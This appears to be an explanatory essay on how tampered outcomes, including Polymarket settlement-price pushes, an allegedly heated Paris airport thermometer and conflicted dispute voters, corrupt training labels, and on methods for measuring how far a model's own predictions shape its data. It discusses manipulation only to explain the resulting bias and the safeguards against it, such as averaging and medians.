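A trader who raises the price by 0.06% for ten seconds now raises the settlement price by only 0.01%. To raise the settlement price by the full 0.06%, she would have to hold the price up for a whole minute while other traders sold to her.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. Using the same definition of a manipulated cycle and the same profit test, they identified 921 accounts in the earlier period.

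| | 20 May to 6 August | 14 August to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in final-ten-second order flow since 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Side priced below 10 cents won after a push in its favour | 27% | 2.5% |
| Side priced below 10 cents won in normal cycles | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the 921 accounts in manipulated cycles | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Part of the sharp fall in profits could have happened without any change in the rules, because accounts chosen for their winnings in one period will include lucky ones, whose luck won't continue in the next. The win rates are better evidence because they don't depend on choosing accounts by profit. However, the two sets of rates aren't exactly comparable, because the study measured prices 10 seconds before the close in the first period and 60 seconds before it in the second.

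Bloomberg reported on the study in mid-July, and the publicity may also have deterred some manipulators. Dai and colleagues found little sign that anyone had begun to spread a push over the full minute, though 79 days may be too short to rule that out.

Combining prices from many exchanges had not protected the original contract. Arbitrage traders keep prices on different exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of one another, so pushing the price on Binance soon moves it on the others. Using multiple sources is a safeguard only if interfering with one leaves the rest unchanged.

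### A temperature sensor at a Paris airport

Separate weather stations meet that condition, because heating one thermometer does not affect another several kilometres away. But until April 2026, Polymarket used a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris.

On 15 April the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and then began to fall. That evening the recorded temperature jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. It had also jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April. Each spike set that day's official high.

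NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one bettor staked $119 on the second date and made a profit of $21,398. The $1 contracts must therefore have cost little more than half a cent each, so traders had considered the outcome almost impossible. A bet on the earlier date won about $14,000. NPR also cites an analysis that found no such spike at any other station in the area.

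Meteorologists suspected that someone had heated the sensor, and users of a weather forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) note in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that nobody had confirmed the cause. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and sensor data, but its spokesman declined to give details elsewhere.

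Investigators do not appear to have published any conclusions. In late April, Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reported that there had been no arrests and that nobody knew who the bettor was. In *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in May, the historian Jamie Pietruska still described the tampering as alleged. No arrest, charge or established cause seems to have been reported since. The evidence that the readings were false is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who or what caused them.

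Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), so the suspect readings remained the official outcomes for those bets. The switch also left the market dependent on one sensor.

Using several stations would help more, if their readings were combined well. Suppose five stations record highs of 18.2, 18.3, 18.4, 18.4 and 18.8°C, and someone heats the last to 21.9°C. The mean rises from 18.4 to 19.0°C, which could still change who wins a bet. The median, or middle value, stays at 18.4°C, and a cheat would have to tamper with at least three stations to raise it much. A median would sometimes hide a real local difference, so the contract would have to be about the Paris area rather than one airport.

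The daily high is also unusually easy to manipulate, because a few minutes of false heat can set it. By comparison, a 5°C error lasting half an hour would raise the 24-hour average temperature by only about 0.1°C.

Gamblers tried to influence weather records long before prediction markets existed. Pietruska cites an 1871 report of speculators blocking rain gauge pipes, and describes bettors in American cities in the 1920s who offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify temperatures. Bets that depend on news reports create a similar temptation. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

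### Voters who have bet on the result

People sometimes dispute an outcome even when they agree on the facts. In spring 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether that counted.

Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, an outside service whose token holders vote on the answer. People with more tokens have more votes, and most voters are anonymous. In the ceasefire case, holders of 87% of the tokens voted that the truce covered Hezbollah.

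Nothing stops people from voting on their own bets. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of votes and linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five of the total, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The true number may be higher, because the newspaper could count only the accounts it had linked to voters.

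A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly or changed a result. The foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation. One voter who regularly bet on disputes argued that people with money at stake research them more carefully than others, who spend five minutes at most. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote.

UMA fines people who vote with the minority. The fine is supposed to encourage correct answers, but it rewards voters for predicting the majority. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes, so a small token holder who wants to avoid a fine has a reason to copy them even when they seem to be wrong. Adding more voters would give little protection if they all followed the same few accounts.

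### What false outcomes do to a model

A model that learns from settled bets treats each official outcome as the right answer, or *label*. Interfering with the outcome can make the label wrong even when the signals are accurate, whereas poisoned inputs give the model misleading signals. Collecting more data of the same kind will not correct wrong labels.

Suppose an event really happens 10% of the time, but the official source also reports it in 5% of the cases in which it didn't happen. If q is the true rate, e the share of non-events recorded as events, and f the share of events recorded as non-events, then

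recorded rate = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × e.

With q = 10%, e = 5% and f = 0, the recorded rate is 14.5%. A model trained on 1,000 cases would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With 100,000 cases the standard error would fall to 0.11 points, but the estimate would still centre on 14.5% rather than the true rate of 10%.

Testing on held-out cases would not reveal the mistake, because their labels come from the same source. A forecaster who said 14.5% would even score better than one who correctly said 10%. The 14.5% forecast is better for someone who only wants to win bets, since bets are paid according to the official outcome, but someone who wants to know about the event itself can use that outcome only as a proxy.

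In the Bitcoin case, the official price may have been a real market price, so the label was correct under the contract's rules. It was still poor evidence of where Bitcoin was heading, because part of the final price move soon reversed. A model trained on contracts from before August 2026 could also learn that heavy late buying often turns a losing bet into a winning one, which was no longer true once Polymarket started averaging the price.

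If the error rates are known, the owner can recover the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − e) / (1 − e − f).

In the example, (14.5% − 5%) / 95% = 10%. But the owner cannot estimate e from the official records alone, because a true rate of 10% with false reports and a true rate of 14.5% without them produce the same records. The owner needs an independent check, such as comparing a random sample of official temperatures with nearby stations. A few hundred checked outcomes could be more useful than another 100,000 unchecked ones.

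Averaging would also protect the trading firm's own target, the return between closing prices, from a burst of late orders. If someone raises the price by 1% for the last two minutes of the day, the closing price is 1% too high, but the average over the last half hour is only about 0.07% too high. But the firm could earn exactly the averaged return only by spreading its own trades over the same half hour.

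The formula for the true rate assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere, but people are more likely to interfere when it is cheap and could change the result. In Dai and colleagues' data, 44% of the manipulated cycles fell at weekends, compared with 27% of normal ones. A model that used the day of the week as a signal might learn that unlikely bets do better on Saturdays. Removing every suspicious cycle would create a different bias by leaving too few close results, because almost 19% of the manipulated cycles were close to even odds just before the end, compared with about 4% of normal ones.

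## Measuring how far a model moves its own data

Even when nobody has tampered with the recorded outcomes, they don't show how much the model changed them. Suppose a hospital's model forecasts that 30% of high-risk patients will return within a month, and only 20% do. The forecasts may have prompted follow-up care that kept patients well, or a better drug may have arrived that year while the follow-up care did nothing. In both cases, the error is ten percentage points and retraining would lower the forecast to 20%. But if the hospital then stopped the follow-up care, readmissions would rise back to 30% only in the first case.

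Steady accuracy doesn't show how far a model moves its data either, because a self-fulfilling forecast looks correct in the records. The model's effect can also offset an outside change. For example, fading interest in a share might lower the return after a busy day from 0.3% to 0.2%, while a trading firm's growing orders add 0.1 percentage points. The firm's forecast of 0.3% would then stay right.

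### When the signals determine the prediction

An operator could record every prediction and look for its effect in the data. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study a method in which a second model forecasts the outcome from both the signals and the first model's prediction. The aim is to learn how a case's outcome would change if someone changed its prediction but not its signals.

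The difficulty is that the signals usually determine the prediction completely. The trading firm's line gives a forecast of 0.3% on every day with 200 mentions, so the firm never sees such a day with any other forecast. Suppose that

return = natural return + α × forecast,

where the natural return is what would follow if the firm did not trade, and α is the strength of the forecast's influence. If returns after 200 mentions average 0.3%, all three rows of the table fit the data.

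| Influence α | Natural return | Return at the current forecast of 0.3% | Return if a new model forecast 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.60% |

The same ambiguity exists at every other mention count, so more data would not resolve it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when the signals fully determine the prediction, nobody can identify the prediction's effect without further assumptions.

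Ignoring the influence is costly when the firm changes its model. For squared error, their analysis implies that a model fitted under the old forecasts gains an extra error of

α² × average squared difference between the old and new forecasts.

With α = 0.5 and a forecast that moves from 0.3% to 0.6%, the old relation misses by 0.15 points.

Adding the recorded prediction as an input can make a model perform worse. In a test that combined US census records with simulated outcomes, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the prediction, because the prediction already summarised the signals. It then failed when a different predictor went into use, and did worse than a model that had ignored predictions.

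### Conditions that make the effect measurable

Adding a small random amount to each forecast solves the problem. Two days with 200 mentions then get different forecasts, and the firm can estimate α from the returns that follow. However, the firm can draw conclusions only about forecasts that the random amounts could have produced. In simulations with 200,000 cases, even slight noise was enough, but with less data, the errors grew as the new model differed more from the old one.

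Sometimes the predictions already contain randomness. A college may predict a student's performance from a test score that partly reflects luck on the day. That luck changes the prediction but not the student's ability, so an analyst who knows how noisy the test is can use this variation to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of ability.

Without randomness, the shape of the forecast can help. Suppose the natural return is c × m, where m is the number of mentions, but the firm's forecast is a curve, u × m + v × m². Then

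return = (c + αu) × m + αv × m².

The firm knows v, so the curvature of the returns gives α. This method requires the natural relation to be simpler than the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this condition to hold often, because modern models tend to be more complex than the relations they describe. But if returns naturally level off at high counts, the analyst will mistake that bend for the firm's influence.

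A cutoff can also separate the effects. The firm buys above 150 mentions, and days with 149 and 151 mentions should otherwise be almost alike. If returns average 0.20% just below the cutoff and 0.28% just above it, the purchases probably account for nearly all of the difference. This estimate applies only near 150 mentions, unless the firm assumes its purchases would raise returns by the same amount at any count. The estimate would also be too low if a large shareholder knew the cutoff and sold whenever the count passed it, since her sales would hide part of the effect.

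Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers have applied the "predicting from predictions" method to Wisconsin's warning system for students at risk of dropping out. If the warnings bring help that works, students with a high predicted risk should do better than expected from their records alone.

All these methods require the operator to have stored its predictions, which few public data sets include. They also assume that predictions change outcomes but not signals, which is doubtful for the trading firm because its purchases can also raise the mention count.

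### Withholding some predictions

An experiment needs fewer assumptions. The operator acts on a random subset of the predictions and compares the outcomes with those of the rest. This measures the effect of the prediction itself, whereas exploration uses similar randomness to fill gaps in the records.

Suppose the firm follows many shares and its model produces 20,000 buy signals in a year. For each signal, the program buys or does nothing, with equal probability. Shares return 0.30% on average over the day after the 10,000 signals it acts on, and 0.18% after the 10,000 it ignores. The difference of 0.12 percentage points estimates the effect of the firm's orders, so two fifths of the return the model seemed to predict came from the firm's own buying.

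If daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard error of that difference is

2% × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.028%.

The estimate is therefore about four standard errors from zero. Both groups contain shares from the same days, so movements of the whole market largely cancel. A firm that followed one share and received 200 signals a year would have a standard error of 0.28% after one year, more than twice the effect, and would need a century of signals to match the precision of the larger experiment.

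The firm could give up fewer trades by buying on every signal and randomly varying its order sizes slightly. But if the variation is a third as large, the firm needs nine times as many signals for the same precision. Other operators may not be free to experiment at all. A lender that randomised its predictions would be assigning interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents.

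### When the withheld group reacts too

The comparison is misleading if the firm's purchases also affect the shares it leaves alone. Traders who see some forum favourites rise may buy the others, which raises returns in the withheld group. Or investors may sell the withheld shares to buy the rising ones, which lowers those returns. The next table assumes that buying every share would add or subtract 0.12 points through these spillovers, and that buying half of them would have half that effect.

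| | No spillover | Others rise too | Others fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return if the firm buys nothing | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Withheld shares in the experiment | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Purchased shares in the experiment | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Return if the firm buys them all | 0.30% | 0.36% | 0.24% |
| True effect of buying them all | 0.12 points | 0.24 points | 0 |

The experiment gives the same result in all three scenarios, although the effect of full deployment ranges from zero to twice the estimate. Changing the prediction for one case is a different intervention from changing the model for everyone, so an experiment on the first may not measure the effect of the second.

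The firm can test for spillovers by varying how many signals it acts on. Suppose it buys on a quarter of them in some weeks and three quarters in others. If there were no spillover, the withheld shares would return 0.18% in both kinds of week. If purchases lifted other shares, the withheld shares would return 0.15% in the weeks with fewer purchases and 0.21% in the weeks with more. If purchases drew money away from other shares, those two figures would be reversed. This test is much less precise, because it compares whole weeks and a year has only 52.

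### Performative power

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a general measure of how much a firm can change what people do by changing its algorithm. The measure, called performative power, is the largest average change per participant that any of the firm's possible actions would cause.

The measure counts the size of each change, so opposite changes do not cancel. If a new recommendation system leads one viewer to watch ten minutes more and another ten minutes less, and leaves a third unaffected, average watch time stays the same but the average size of the change is 6.7 minutes.

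An investigator can set a lower limit on a firm's power by measuring the effect of any one action, without defining the market or knowing the firm's goals. Hardt and colleagues did this using an existing study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second position's average. The result depends on which people, actions and outcomes the investigator counts.

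### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Part of the dispute concerned how much a result's position affects its clicks. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect without Google's cooperation.

The researchers wrote a browser extension that could rearrange a page of search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each new Google search, the extension chose at random between the original page and six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three ordinary results. Of the other three, one hid the shopping boxes, one hid the boxes and the advertisements, and one hid both and swapped the first two results. On Microsoft's Bing, the only change was to swap the first two results.

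Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The analysis used 45,625 of them, after the researchers removed each person's first four days and any pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places lowered the share by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. The effect was larger when the page also showed shopping boxes or advertisements. Among searches that normally produced a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place down on a page with boxes and advertisements than when it came first on a page without them. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

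Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Using clicks to evaluate a search engine's ranking could therefore support several different orders. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first result received more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

The researchers also estimated the possible effect on a shopping site. If Google supplied 80% of its visitors, and 70% of those came while the site ranked first or second, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The 80% and 70% figures are assumptions, and the calculation uses the 66% loss from the small set of searches with shopping boxes.

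The experiment provides strong evidence that position affects clicks, but the participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not represent search users in general. The Bing sample included only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that one rearranged page does not affect a person's later searches. This is plausible for small changes that participants did not seem to notice, but the European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse. If Google made a lasting change for everyone, people might learn to scroll further or use another search engine.

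Clicks also do not show whether people found what they wanted or paid too much for it. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate questions, so a high score does not prove that a platform hurt anyone. The experiment also did not measure whether altered clicks change Google's later rankings, which would complete a feedback loop.

### Checks without an experiment

An operator that cannot randomise can compare outcomes before and after deployment. Suppose returns after a buy signal averaged 0.18% in the year before the trading firm began using its model and 0.30% in the year after. The increase might come from the firm's orders, a rising market, other firms' programs, or paid posts that a manipulation detector missed. The firm can make a better comparison by also tracking shares that produce the same signals but that it does not trade. If their average return rose from 0.18% to 0.25%,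 only 0.05 percentage points of the increase remain to be explained. But the firm may have chosen to trade shares that were already likely to do better, and spillovers could have raised returns on the shares it did not trade.

The firm can also compare live returns with simulated ones. If its strategy earned 0.20% per trade in a simulation on old prices but earns 0.05% in live trading, its own orders may have raised the prices it pays. Rivals may instead have found the signal, or the original result may have been luck. Simulating the strategy on prices from the live period removes the difference in dates, but those prices already include the effect of the firm's orders.

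Close agreement between live and simulated returns does not rule out feedback either. A firm that keeps buying a stock can push up the price, which raises the value of the shares it already holds, but that gain may disappear when it sells. The comparison should therefore use completed trades and the prices the firm received.

Successive rounds of retraining can also yield an estimate of feedback, if nothing else changed between them. Accidental interruptions come closer to an experiment. If the firm's program crashes on 30 days, the firm can compare returns after the signals it missed with returns after those it acted on. But programs may crash most often when trading is unusually heavy. A crash also stops all the firm's purchases at once, so market-wide movements on those days no longer cancel out in the comparison.
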